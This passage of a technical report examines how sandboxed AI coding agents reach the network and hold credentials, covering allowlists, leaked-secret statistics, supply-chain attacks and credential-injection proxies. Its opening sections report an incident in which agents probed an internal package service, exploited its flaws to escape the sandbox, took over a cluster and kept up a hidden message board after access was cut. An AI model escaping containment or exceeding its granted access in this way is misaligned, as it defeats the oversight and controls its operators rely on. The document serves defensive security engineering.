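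3. **Monitor the package service.** Normal use consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. Requests to administration pages, long connections and large outgoing transfers should therefore trigger an alert. This addresses the weeks in which agents exchanged messages and explored the service.
4. **Treat an internal service as internet-facing if untrusted workloads can reach it.** This addresses the assumption that Artifactory was safe because it was inside OpenAI's network. It would also justify separating the service from other internal systems, such as the cluster that agents took over on 19 July.

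The second recommendation would probably have made the most difference. Agents first used their regained access to visit a public bug tracker, which isn't a package registry, so a firewall around Artifactory could have refused the connection. However, the registries on Artifactory's allowlist may be shared too. During the incident, agents stored files in another customer's account on an outside platform and got Artifactory to fetch content from it. If Artifactory had a legitimate reason to use that platform, a rule based on the platform's hostname would have allowed the fetch. Artifactory's outbound rules need the same checks on accounts and paths as the workspace's rules.

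GitLab's account, written two weeks before OpenAI published its full report, makes the escape look faster than it was. It describes agents breaking out within about an hour, using flaws that included the one that gave them administrator access. OpenAI's report dates that access to June and shows that agents had been probing Artifactory since the spring. The longer timeline strengthens the case for monitoring, because OpenAI had weeks to notice the agents' activity.

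A company could also give each workload its own credential, which GitLab's list doesn't include. The company could then see which workload made a request and cut off that workload without stopping the others. The service could also keep the workloads' files separate, if it supports this. Artifactory may not be able to do this on its own. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, the agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July using requests that needed no login. Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to isolate its users from each other. A company that needs strict separation could give each workload a read-only copy of the packages or its own instance of the service.

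For the bug-fixing agent, a suitable package mirror would accept only download requests, connect only to npm, and hold no credentials for other internal systems. The company could also fill the mirror in advance and disconnect it from the internet while the agent works, but would then have to update it before any job that needed a new package.

### Did the allowlist fail, or was it badly drawn?

The incident can look like evidence that allowlists don't work against capable models. OpenAI's list allowed only one service, a commercial product that many companies use for the same purpose. The flaws were unknown, so OpenAI couldn't have patched them in advance. After OpenAI repaired the service in July, agents found another way out within two days. A longer list gives agents more software to attack.

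But the rule against direct connections worked. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent reached the internet only by going through Artifactory. With an open network, it wouldn't have needed to find a flaw.

OpenAI's list of allowed destinations had only one entry, but that entry allowed far too much. Agents needed to download packages, and OpenAI gave them access to a complete service with administration functions, shared storage and a broad internet connection. Anthropic made much the same mistake with its own API.

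So the evidence better supports the view that this allowlist was badly drawn, though that is easier to judge in hindsight. The Artifactory entry followed ordinary good practice, and the danger came from Artifactory's own connections, which don't appear in the workspace's policy. A reviewer who read only the list of destinations would probably have approved it.

A better list wouldn't have removed the risk completely either. The proxies and firewalls that enforce it are software and can fail too. Anthropic says its own custom proxy failed in Cowork while the standard isolation software held up. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* reasonably concludes from GitLab's analysis that companies should keep the sandbox but stop treating allowed services as trusted. A company should assume that an agent might take over any service on the list, and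 check what that service could reach and which keys it holds.

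## Why does a key stored in each workspace create exposure?

The simplest way to give an agent access to a service is to put an API key in its workspace. But the key is usually copied elsewhere, and any program that finds a copy can use it. A company with hundreds of workspaces has to keep every copy secret, so the risk grows with the number of agents it runs.

### One key, many copies

Suppose the company gives the bug-fixing agent a GitHub token in an *environment variable*, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Programs normally pass these variables on to any program they launch, so npm, the test suite and every package's install script get the token too. *Secrets Are the Real Payload* (Trent, 2026) describes environment variables as the most reliable target for attackers.

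Tools such as Git can also save the token in a configuration file so nobody has to enter it again. Agents add more of these files because the settings for MCP servers often include keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without handing over a permanent key.

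If someone types the token in a command, the shell saves the token in its history file. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that the token also appears in the machine's list of running programs and their arguments. Typing a variable name instead keeps the token out of the history, but the token still appears in that list.

Printing values is a normal way to debug a program. Suppose a test fails and a debugging message prints the whole request, including the token. The message goes into a log file, and perhaps to a central logging service. Like all tool output, it also enters the model's context, so the key can end up with another company. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. They found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills, and debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities.

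From then on, each call to the model includes the token, and the provider may keep a record of those calls. Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the documentation for a product that keeps keys away from agents, warns that a key could end up in training data. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list conversation history, memory stores, generated code and error messages as other places where a key can spread. The company can delete its own files, but deletion of the provider's records depends on the provider's terms. Many companies scan their repositories for secrets, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that a scanner can miss these leaks because the agent's output may never be saved as a file.

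The agent might also copy the token into a test, or include the configuration file in a commit. The token then stays in Git's history even if a later commit removes it. If the company saves the workspace as an image so that future jobs start faster, the image includes the file containing the token, and every workspace created from that image starts with a copy.

For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian examined data that a worm had collected from thousands of machines. It found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches.

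### Why any program in the workspace can use the key

File permissions usually apply to user accounts, not to individual programs. A developer can make the token's file private, which stops other accounts on the machine from opening it, but every program the developer runs can still read it. In most workspaces, the agent, the package installer and the tests run under one account. On Linux, a program can usually also read the environment variables of other programs under the same account.

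An operating system's keychain protects a key better than a file does because it can control which applications read each secret. Docker recommends using a keychain for this reason. But an agent with a command line can get the key by running an approved application. For example, GitHub's command-line tool has a command that prints its stored token for use in scripts.

The token is a *bearer* key, which works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use it from outside the workspace. GitHub can't tell from the token alone whether a request came from the agent, the developer or a thief. Some services let the owner restrict a key to certain network addresses or give it an expiry date. Without such limits, the key works from anywhere until someone cancels it.

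A thief can wait weeks before using a stolen key. Akamai (2026) describes how attackers broke into the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 with a personal access token they had stolen three weeks earlier. They used the token to tamper with software that other companies ran in their automated builds, which appears to have given them those companies' keys as well.

### The arithmetic of 600 workspaces

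Suppose the company gives each of 600 developers an agent workspace with four keys, for the model provider, GitHub, a private package registry and a test database. It then has 2,400 copies to protect, even if each key is stored only once in its workspace. If each key had eight copies, as on the machines GitGuardian examined, there would be more than 19,000.

Suppose also that each workspace has a 0.1% chance of leaking its keys in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one workspace stays safe is 0.999, so the chance that all 600 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 600 times, or about 55%. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

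```
1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 0.45
```

The company therefore has about a 45% chance of a leak each year, even though any one workspace would leak only once in a thousand years on average.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the leak rate. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 6%, while at 1% a leak is almost certain.

The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because the workspaces probably install many of the same packages. One malicious package could collect keys from all 600 on the same day. If every leak happened this way and each workspace still had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of any leak that year would be 0.1%, but a leak would expose all 2,400 copies. The average number of leaking workspaces is 0.6 a year whether they leak independently or all together. A real company needs to plan for both occasional small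 leaks and the exposure of every copy at once.

### One shared key or a separate key for each workspace

The 2,400 copies could be of only four keys, if all the workspaces share one key per service. Or the company could create a separate key for each service in each workspace, which makes 2,400 different keys.

| | One key per service, shared by all 600 workspaces | A separate key for each workspace |
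|---|---|---|
| **Damage from one leak** | The thief can do whatever any of the workspaces can do with that service | The thief can do what one workspace can do, if the company has limited its key |
| **Attribution** | The service's log has the same key for every request | The log identifies the workspace |
| **Revocation** | Cancelling the key stops work in all 600 workspaces | Cancelling the key stops work in one |
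| **Administrative work** | Four keys to create, but 600 workspaces to update whenever one changes | 2,400 keys to create, record, renew and cancel, which requires automation |

Separate keys are better in the first three respects. Attribution mattered in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for example, where many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. Separate keys also make it easier to cancel a key on suspicion alone, because a false alarm interrupts only one job. With a shared key, someone has to decide whether to stop 600 agents before knowing whether anything is wrong.

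The damage a thief can do with a stolen token depends on its permissions. If all 600 GitHub tokens can change every repository the company owns, a thief who gets one can do as much harm as with a shared token. Each token should cover only the repositories that its workspace needs.

The administrative work also affects security, because someone has to know a key exists in order to cancel it. According to the *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) by Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, a malicious package ran on the company's build machines on 11 May 2026 and stole credentials. The company replaced every credential it believed the malware had reached, but missed one. On 14 May, an attacker used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

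Grafana Labs then suspended all its GitHub applications and froze non-critical code changes. Eight days later, it began lifting the freeze one repository at a time, first moving each repository to a service that issues narrow, short-lived credentials (explained in the next section). The investigation found no access to customers' production systems.

A company that creates 2,400 keys by hand would probably miss more than one in the same situation, so it should create them automatically and record where each one is.

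Separate keys can reduce the damage from a leak, but they don't make one less likely, so the 45% figure stays the same. They also help much less when one package infects every workspace. The attacker then gets all 2,400 keys, which together give at least as much access as the four shared ones, and the company has to cancel 2,400 keys instead of four. Any program in a workspace can still read the keys stored there.

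### What counts of leaked secrets show

GitGuardian has the largest set of figures on leaked keys. Its latest annual report, published in March 2026, counts 28.65 million new *hardcoded* secrets (keys and passwords written directly into a file) in public GitHub commits from 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it benefits when companies find these numbers alarming. Its software looks for known formats and uses machine learning to recognise less regular secrets, so the total is an estimate. However, the company reprocessed its older data with the same false-alarm filter to make the years comparable. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, faster than leaks, so secrets per commit fell slightly. The growth in leaks seems to come mainly from people publishing more code rather than from greater carelessness.

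The figures for AI-assisted commits need similar care. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly figures are more useful because they show change over time. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the same as the human-only rate.

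The yearly figure of 3.2% is higher than any monthly figure, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two differently. The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. Its commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits for much of the year, and its early users may have worked on different kinds of projects. GitGuardian notes that the decline followed the release of a new model in September, but better software around the model could also explain it. With this decline, the claim that AI-assisted commits leak twice as often was out of date by the end of 2025, at least for Claude Code.

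The evidence about agent configuration files is more direct. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which still worked. The most common working types were Google API keys and database connection strings. GitGuardian blames popular MCP servers' setup guides, many of which tell users to put the key in the configuration file. It recommends using environment variables that a secrets manager fills in. This would keep keys out of commits, but a malicious program in the workspace could still read them.

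Agents' workspaces and posts have also leaked keys. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users of the personal assistant OpenClaw had made public. One set of credentials gave full control of a financial technology startup's Kubernetes cluster. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 strings formatted like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. Some of these strings may be examples or fakes.

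Public leaks are probably only part of the problem. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found secrets in 18% of the container images it scanned in registries accidentally left open to the internet. About 15% of those secrets still worked. In several cases, the owner closed the registry but didn't revoke the keys, so anyone who had already copied them could keep using them.

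The slow response to leaks may matter more than the number of leaks. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked and worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. GitGuardian says this is because the same key may be in build systems, several repositories and container images, and nobody wants to cancel it without knowing what will break. Some owners may also have ignored a leak because the key was unimportant, but GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are low-impact, which would explain only a small part of the 64%.

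### Packages that collected developers' keys

Malicious packages steal keys from places that never appear on GitHub. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 infected systems. GitGuardian could count them because the malware posted the stolen data in public GitHub repositories, which GitGuardian copied before GitHub deleted them. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked.

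The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in them, of which 11,168 worked. A single token can therefore expose many keys that were never in the workspace.

The Nx malware also tried to use AI command-line tools on the infected machines to search for secrets. It targeted these tools on 366 systems, but only 95 produced the requested file. Some of the tools explicitly refused, which GitGuardian considers a useful accidental defence. But the malware's own code could search for keys without a model, so a refusal didn't protect the keys.

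The first Shai-Hulud worm followed in September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. GitGuardian based its estimate of eight places per secret on data from a second version in November. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 infected machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. By its published counts, 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, although the text of its report gives the figure as about 30%.

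The infected machines all installed a particular set of packages, so they are not a random sample. They may still be a good guide to agent workspaces, because 59% of them were automated build machines rather than personal computers. Like an agent's workspace, a build machine installs packages and runs tests without anyone watching, and often needs keys to publish the result.

There were several comparable attacks in 2026:

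- **LiteLLM, March.** The attackers behind the Trivy break-in published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting programs to AI models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. Willison (2026) notes that it also read shell histories.
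- **TanStack, May.** Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). This is the attack that reached Grafana Labs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* describes it as part of a larger wave that included packages connected to the AI company Mistral.
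- **keyv, August.** Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and put Shai-Hulud malware in keyv and eight related packages.
- **MemOS, September.** Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, describes malware in software that gives AI agents a long-term memory. One of the infected packages was a plugin for OpenClaw.

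Counts of downloads, packages and stolen secrets measure different things, so comparing them can't establish whether the attacks are getting worse. Automated systems may download the same package many times, and a download doesn't always lead to a theft. The cases do show that the 600 workspaces in the example could plausibly leak their keys at about the same time. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, so a company whose workspaces did this could have installed the malware in many of them within hours.

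An allowlist would have helped in some of these attacks. The LiteLLM malware sent its data to a domain that resembled the project's own but didn't belong to it, and a short list of exact domain names would have blocked that. Such a list would probably not have stopped the Nx malware, which sent its data to GitHub.

### When a local key is good enough

Keeping a key in the workspace is simple. The developer sets one variable, every tool can use it, and no other service has to be running. This setup also works offline.

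A central service adds settings that someone can get wrong. Kenney and colleagues, whose company sells such a service, tested it with two outside APIs. With one, the service put the key in a request header, but the API expected it in the web address, so the request failed. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't use the API until someone corrected the setting. If the key had been stored locally, the agent's own code could have put it in the web address.

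A local key is reasonable when a thief would gain very little by stealing it. One example is the password for a test database that runs inside the workspace and holds only invented data. The password is useless to anyone who can't already reach the workspace, so moving it to a central service would add work for almost no benefit. A local key is also reasonable for a free service that returns public data, such as weather forecasts, if the owner can replace the key in a few minutes.

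A key's risk depends on everything it gives access to, directly or indirectly, as the Nx attack showed. Even a token that can only read repositories could expose other keys stored in them. A test account also creates risk if its key works on the production system or if someone reuses its password elsewhere.

Small risks can also add up across many workspaces. Suppose each of the 600 workspaces has its own model key with a spending limit of $20 a month. One stolen key could cost the company $20 in a month, but a package that stole all 600 could cost it $12,000. A spending limit also doesn't protect private files that the provider stores for the account.

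Of the four keys in the example, the database password could stay in the workspace if the database runs there and contains no real data. The model key might be acceptable there for one developer with a low spending limit, but probably not for 600. The key for the private package registry gives access to the company's own code, and the GitHub token can change that code, so both should be kept elsewhere.

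## How can an agent use a key that it never holds?

In *credential injection*, a program in the workspace sends a request without the real key, and a proxy outside the workspace adds the key before forwarding the request. This works because GitHub checks the token when the request arrives, after the proxy has added it. The bug-fixing agent can then open a pull request even though nothing in its workspace can read the GitHub token.

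### One request, before and after the proxy

Docker Sandboxes work this way for coding agents on a developer's own computer. The developer stores the GitHub token on the computer, outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that normally holds the token contains a *placeholder*, a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. The placeholder is needed because many tools won't run without a key. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, a guide to running agents on Google's Gemini API, sets the token to `dummy` because GitHub's command-line tool checks for a token before it sends anything.

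When the agent opens a pull request, the request leaves the workspace like this, with `example` standing for the company's name:

```
POST /repos/example/shop/pulls
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
```

GitHub receives this:

```
POST /repos/example/shop/pulls
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <the real GitHub token>
```

A proxy has to do five things in between:

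1. **Identify the workspace.** Different workspaces may have different keys, so the proxy needs to know which one sent the request. The demonstration in ZenML's *Credential proxy* gives each run its own password for the proxy. Ghosh's Tracekit Box gives each virtual machine its own proxy on a private channel, so it needs no password.
2. **Check the destination.** The proxy checks that the network policy allows the host and that this key may go there.
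3. **Decrypt the request.** The agent's tool encrypts the request for GitHub, so the proxy has to use TLS interception to read and change it.
4. **Replace the header.** Docker's proxy looks up the token on the host computer and overwrites the `Authorization` header.
5. **Forward the request.** The proxy opens a second encrypted connection and should check that the certificate really belongs to GitHub. Otherwise it could hand the real token to an impostor.

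Docker adds keys only to HTTPS requests. It forwards plain HTTP requests without the real key, which anyone along the route could otherwise read.

In ZenML's demonstration, an agent fetches a page from a private wiki, and the proxy's log shows that the proxy added the `Authorization` header. A request that bypasses the proxy gets an authentication error from the wiki. While the job runs, the proxy's environment variables contain the wiki token, but a search of the agent's environment variables doesn't find it.

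Docker normally stores keys in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without one, it uses an ordinary file, protected only by file permissions. The developer can also give Docker a reference to a key in 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager, or a command that prints the key. Docker then fetches the key on the host and reuses it for 55 minutes by default, according to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*. The programs that fetch keys must be outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, the agent could alter a program that later runs on the host with the developer's access.

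If the 600 developers at the company from the previous section use local keychains, the four keys are out of the workspaces, but every laptop still has a copy of each key. If Docker fetches the keys from a central store, the company can change a key once, and each proxy will start using the new one when its cached copy expires.

### Why each key needs an exact host and header

The proxy needs a list of the hosts that may receive each key. If it replaced the placeholder in every request, the malicious script from the bug report could send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would fill in the real token.

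This list is separate from the allowlist because the agent may need to reach many hosts that should not receive its GitHub token. NVIDIA's *Providers* says that OpenShell makes the two checks independently. If the network policy allows `uploads.example.com` but the GitHub key isn't bound to it, a request to that host carrying the GitHub placeholder fails with an error. Binding a key to a host also doesn't give the agent network access to that host.

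When a user stores a key as a "network secret" in Claude Code's cloud environments and lists the hosts it applies to, sessions can generally reach those hosts even if the network setting would otherwise block them, according to Anthropic. The user doesn't have to enter each host twice, but someone who reviews only the allowlist will miss these destinations.

Wildcards are as risky here as they are in an allowlist, so Tracekit Box accepts only exact hostnames. Docker allows wildcards for keys on a developer's computer, but Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* rules them out for custom keys in its cloud sandboxes.

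Checking that a request goes to the right host isn't enough to protect the token. If the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to GitHub, a misled agent could put the placeholder in a public comment, and GitHub would publish the real token. Docker's design for *custom secrets*, which cover services Docker has no built-in settings for, once had this weakness. An older documentation page, Docker's *Credentials*, says the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to the right domain, including the body. The current version replaces it only in particular headers and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

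Some services require the key outside the headers, so a proxy that changes only headers can't work with them. OpenShell can also replace placeholders in the web address and, if the operator turns this on, in request bodies and in text messages over a WebSocket (a connection that stays open for messages in both directions). NVIDIA limits the risk by binding a key to a path as well as a host and port, so a key that the proxy can put into the body of a login request can't end up in the body of a comment.

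A placeholder in the wrong place can also be a useful warning. Tracekit Box blocks a misplaced placeholder on any connection that the proxy reads and records the attempt. A sandbox that forwards the placeholder unchanged protects the key equally well, but the operator may never learn that a program tried to send the placeholder somewhere else.

Even a correctly placed key can come back in the response. For example, a service might return an error message that repeats the request's headers, and any program in the workspace could then read the real key. After Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret, it searches the response for that secret, including in three common encodings, and masks it. The proxy doesn't do this for Docker's built-in services, such as GitHub and the main model providers. The risk there is probably small, since a large provider has good reason not to repeat its customers'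 keys.

Masking can make a response unreadable to the program that requested it, and it can miss keys. Docker's proxy rejects partial responses to these requests, since they might contain only part of a key, but it doesn't check WebSocket messages. A service could also split the key across several fields, which a search for the whole key would miss. OpenShell doesn't alter responses, so its operators have to rely on the service not to repeat the key.

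### Other designs

TLS interception requires every program in the workspace to trust the proxy's certificate. For calls to a model, it is often simpler to send requests to the company's own *model gateway*. Most tools that call models have a setting for the provider's web address, and the company can enter the gateway's address there instead. The gateway has its own certificate, so it doesn't have to impersonate the provider. It adds the company's key to each request and passes the request on to the provider.

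OpenShell has a gateway like this at `inference.local`. According to NVIDIA, it replaces any key and model name the program supplies with the ones the operator configured. This could also prevent the upload attack on Anthropic's API described earlier, because an attacker's key would never reach the provider. But NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* notes that if a program calls a provider's normal address, only the network policy applies. The operator therefore has to leave that address off the allowlist.

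Coder, which makes software for hosting developers' workspaces, offers a similar gateway. Coder's *Authentication* describes a proxy for tools that can't change the provider's address, but the proxy, unlike the gateway, requires installing a certificate. By default, Coder lets users supply their own model keys, which the gateway forwards. An attacker who controls the workspace could presumably supply a key too, so a company that doesn't need this option should turn it off.

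In Coder Agents, another of Coder's designs, the loop that calls the model and chooses the next action runs in the control plane, the central system that manages the workspaces. The workspace only runs the resulting commands, so it doesn't need a model key or a gateway token.

For services other than models, some products intercept traffic without using proxy settings. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy in the sandbox's network path, so even programs that ignore proxy settings go through it. The proxy can also get a key from the customer's own login service. It sends the service the destination's name and port, receives the headers to add, and keeps them for a set time. The proxy can therefore use a different key for each user without storing any of them permanently. If the login service fails, the proxy rejects the agent's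 request.

A *Git proxy* is built for one service. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says that GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine in sessions that Anthropic hosts. Git uses a limited credential instead, which Anthropic's proxy verifies and swaps for the user's token. Because the proxy handles only GitHub traffic, it can apply rules that a general proxy wouldn't have. It serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it blocks branch deletion. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can change, so a company that wants such a limit has to set it on GitHub.

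These restrictions also block some ordinary work. Anthropic's proxy rejects all requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface, which the usual commands for managing pull requests and issues depend on. The agent has to use GitHub's older interface instead, without the features that exist only in GraphQL.

A *tool server* can hold a key in much the same way. The agent asks the server to perform an action, such as creating a pull request, and the server contacts GitHub with its own key. Docker runs a gateway on the host that authenticates to MCP servers for the agent. The server's location matters because a server that runs in the agent's workspace has its key there too. OpenAI distinguishes between tool servers that connect from its own service and those that connect from the customer's environment.

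### Short-lived tokens and setup-only secrets

The designs above can all use a permanent key. Another approach is to replace that key with tokens that expire soon after they are issued. The attackers in the Trivy break-in used a GitHub token three weeks after stealing it, and a one-hour token would have expired by then.

The issuer has to verify who is asking for a token. With *workload identity*, the platform that started the workspace identifies it in a signed statement, which might name the project and the job. The issuer checks the signature, looks up what that job may do, and returns a token with only those permissions, so nobody has to store a permanent key for the job. Grafana Labs switched its repositories to short-lived credentials after its break-in in May.

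Limiting a token's permissions is as important as limiting its lifetime. In Ellipsis' *Cloud Agents*, for example, an agent that rewrites pull request descriptions has no reason to push code, so its GitHub token doesn't include that permission. The user can also restrict the token to particular repositories.

Even with workload identity, an infected package can get a token if any program in the workspace can request one from the cloud's metadata service. It's safer to give the identity to the gateway. OpenShell's gateway can use its own AWS identity to request temporary AWS credentials, which OpenShell's proxy then uses on the agent's behalf while the workspace holds only placeholders.

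Codex in the cloud instead limits when a key is present. OpenAI provides secrets to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. This works for the key to the company's private package registry if the job installs all its packages during setup, but not for a key that the project needs later. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a forum post, a developer explains that their Python code calls several language models, so it needs the keys for as long as the container runs. The developer could use ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task, but then the agent could read the keys.

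Removing a secret after setup also doesn't help if an infected package has already leaked it during setup, when the network is open. A setup script might have written the secret to a configuration file that stays in the workspace.

Claude Code's network secrets have the opposite limitation. Setup scripts can't use them, because Claude Code doesn't connect to the proxy that adds them until the script has finished. Docker lets the author of a sandbox configuration choose whether each key is available during installation or during normal running. If only the installation needs a key for a particular host, then before the agent starts, the proxy stops adding keys to requests to that host.

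| Design | What programs in the workspace can read | What it works with | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that intercepts TLS, as in Docker | A placeholder, and sometimes a password for the proxy | Most HTTPS services, but not programs that accept only one certificate | The proxy, its certificate authority and its key store |
| Model gateway, as in Coder or OpenShell | The gateway's address, and often a token for it | Model calls from tools that can change the provider's address | The gateway, which also sees every prompt |
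| Git proxy or tool server | A limited credential or a connection to the server | Only the operations that the proxy or server supports | The checks it makes on each operation |
| Short-lived token placed in the workspace | The token, until it expires | Any service that accepts such tokens | The issuer and its rules for granting tokens |
| Setup-only secret, as in Codex cloud | The key during setup, then nothing if setup leaves no copy | Any service, but only during setup | Every package and script that runs during setup |

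A company can combine these designs. The bug-fixing agent might use a model gateway, a Git proxy and a setup-only key for the package registry. Every design except those in the last two rows of the table depends on a service that holds or can obtain many keys, which makes that service a valuable target.

### What remains in the workspace

A gateway must determine whose requests to complete, often by checking a token stored in the workspace. That token is also a credential, and any program in the workspace can read it, just as it could have read the original key.

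Coder's gateway accepts the same token that the developer uses for the rest of Coder's API. Coder's *Client Configuration* describes how an administrator can place the developer's session token in the workspace automatically. A thief in the workspace can't take the model provider's key, but can take a token that works for everything the developer can do in Coder, which might include reaching the developer's other workspaces. A service account with few permissions would be a safer source for an agent's token.

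A token for a gateway should therefore have few permissions. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a token for its agent sandboxes that can reach only the proxy and use only the sets of keys assigned to it. OpenAI's system for running agents in a customer's own environment similarly leaves a key there that authorises no API action except connecting environments.

The token should also expire when the job ends. The 21st.dev token expires before its sandbox can. Coder lets users choose the lifetime. Its documentation uses a 30-day token as an example but recommends shorter lifetimes for automated work. If an agent finishes in an hour, a 30-day token remains usable for weeks afterward. Deleting a Coder token cancels it immediately, but someone has to notice the theft first.

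Finally, the token should work only from its own workspace. ZenML recommends replacing the proxy password with certificates that both sides check. This is better, but malicious software can copy the certificate's private key too if it is an ordinary file in the workspace. A private network link is harder to steal because the gateway can identify the workspace from the link. Tracekit Box identifies workspaces this way, so there is no token to steal.

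The company with 600 developers could use a gateway to replace its 2,400 provider keys with 600 gateway tokens. If each token works only from its own workspace and expires after a few hours, a worm that collects all 600 gets very little it can use elsewhere. The worm can still send requests from inside the infected workspaces while they are running.

None of this helps if a real key is also in the workspace. Tracekit Box will not start if it finds the value of a protected key in a workspace file, an environment variable or a command. It would miss any other key, such as a forgotten token in an old configuration file, unless it recognises the file as a type that holds credentials. Docker has an option that passes a service's real login tokens into the sandbox, and warns that this reduces the protection. Users of Claude Code's cloud environments can also expose a key by putting it in an ordinary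 environment variable, which everyone who uses that environment can read.

### Keys that a header can't carry

Some services never receive the secret key. A program calling Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its key to calculate a signature for each request, roughly as follows:

```
signature = HMAC(key derived from the secret and the date, summary of the request)
```

A program signs an AWS request using HMAC, a standard function that combines a key with a message. AWS makes the same calculation and accepts the request if the two signatures match. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* explains that ordinary placeholder replacement can't work here. If the program signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the request contains no copy of the secret for the proxy to replace.

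The proxy has to sign the request again. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes how OpenShell lets the program sign with dummy credentials, removes that signature, and calculates a new one with the real key. When the signature covers the request's body, the proxy needs the whole body before it can sign, and OpenShell limits that body to 10 MiB. For larger uploads, it can instead sign just the headers and forward the body as it arrives. OpenShell can't reproduce signatures for uploads that the program signs piece by piece.

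SSH, which Git can use instead of HTTPS, also proves identity with a signature. Docker uses an *SSH agent*, a program on the host that holds the private keys and signs on request. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the keys. This is weaker than binding a key to one host, because an SSH agent normally signs for any server the program contacts. The network policy therefore has to limit which servers the program can reach. Docker turns this feature on by default, except in some newer sandbox configurations, where it has to be enabled explicitly. A company whose agents use Git only over HTTPS can turn it off.

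OpenShell can replace placeholders only in traffic it can read as HTTP. Databases usually have their own protocols, so OpenShell can't add a password to an ordinary database connection. With many databases, the client uses the password to answer a challenge instead of sending it, so the proxy would also have to take part in the login.

One practical alternative is to have Infisical create single-use database credentials that expire soon afterwards. The agent still holds a password, but the company can limit that password to one test database. The other is to have a tool server run queries with its own database account and return only the results. The server is better if the data is sensitive, because it can reject queries that would delete a table or read too much.

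Package registries are easier to support because installers such as npm usually send their key in a header. Docker's documentation shows npm installing private packages from GitHub with a placeholder instead of a key in the project's settings. Claude Code's cloud environments never add a user's network secrets to requests to npm's own registry or several other public registries, so an agent there has to get private packages another way.

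### Two evaluations

Two papers from autumn 2026 report tests of these designs, both by the people who built the systems. Kenney and four colleagues, who all work for Corvic AI, evaluated the company's product Security Vault. The agent's code selects a *connector*, such as GitHub, and the vault adds the key to requests for that connector's configured host.

On 27 September 2026, the team ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, a source of economic statistics. They set the expected result of each test beforehand. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code had no token. This showed that the network connection worked, which mattered because a sandbox with a broken connection wouldn't have leaked anything either.

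The team then looked for leaked keys in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files, and the GitHub request as the calling program saw it. They also contacted three public services that repeat back whatever they receive, and none had received a key. When they called OpenAI's API, for which the sandbox had no connector, it reported that authentication was missing. The cloud metadata services for AWS and Google didn't respond within six seconds.

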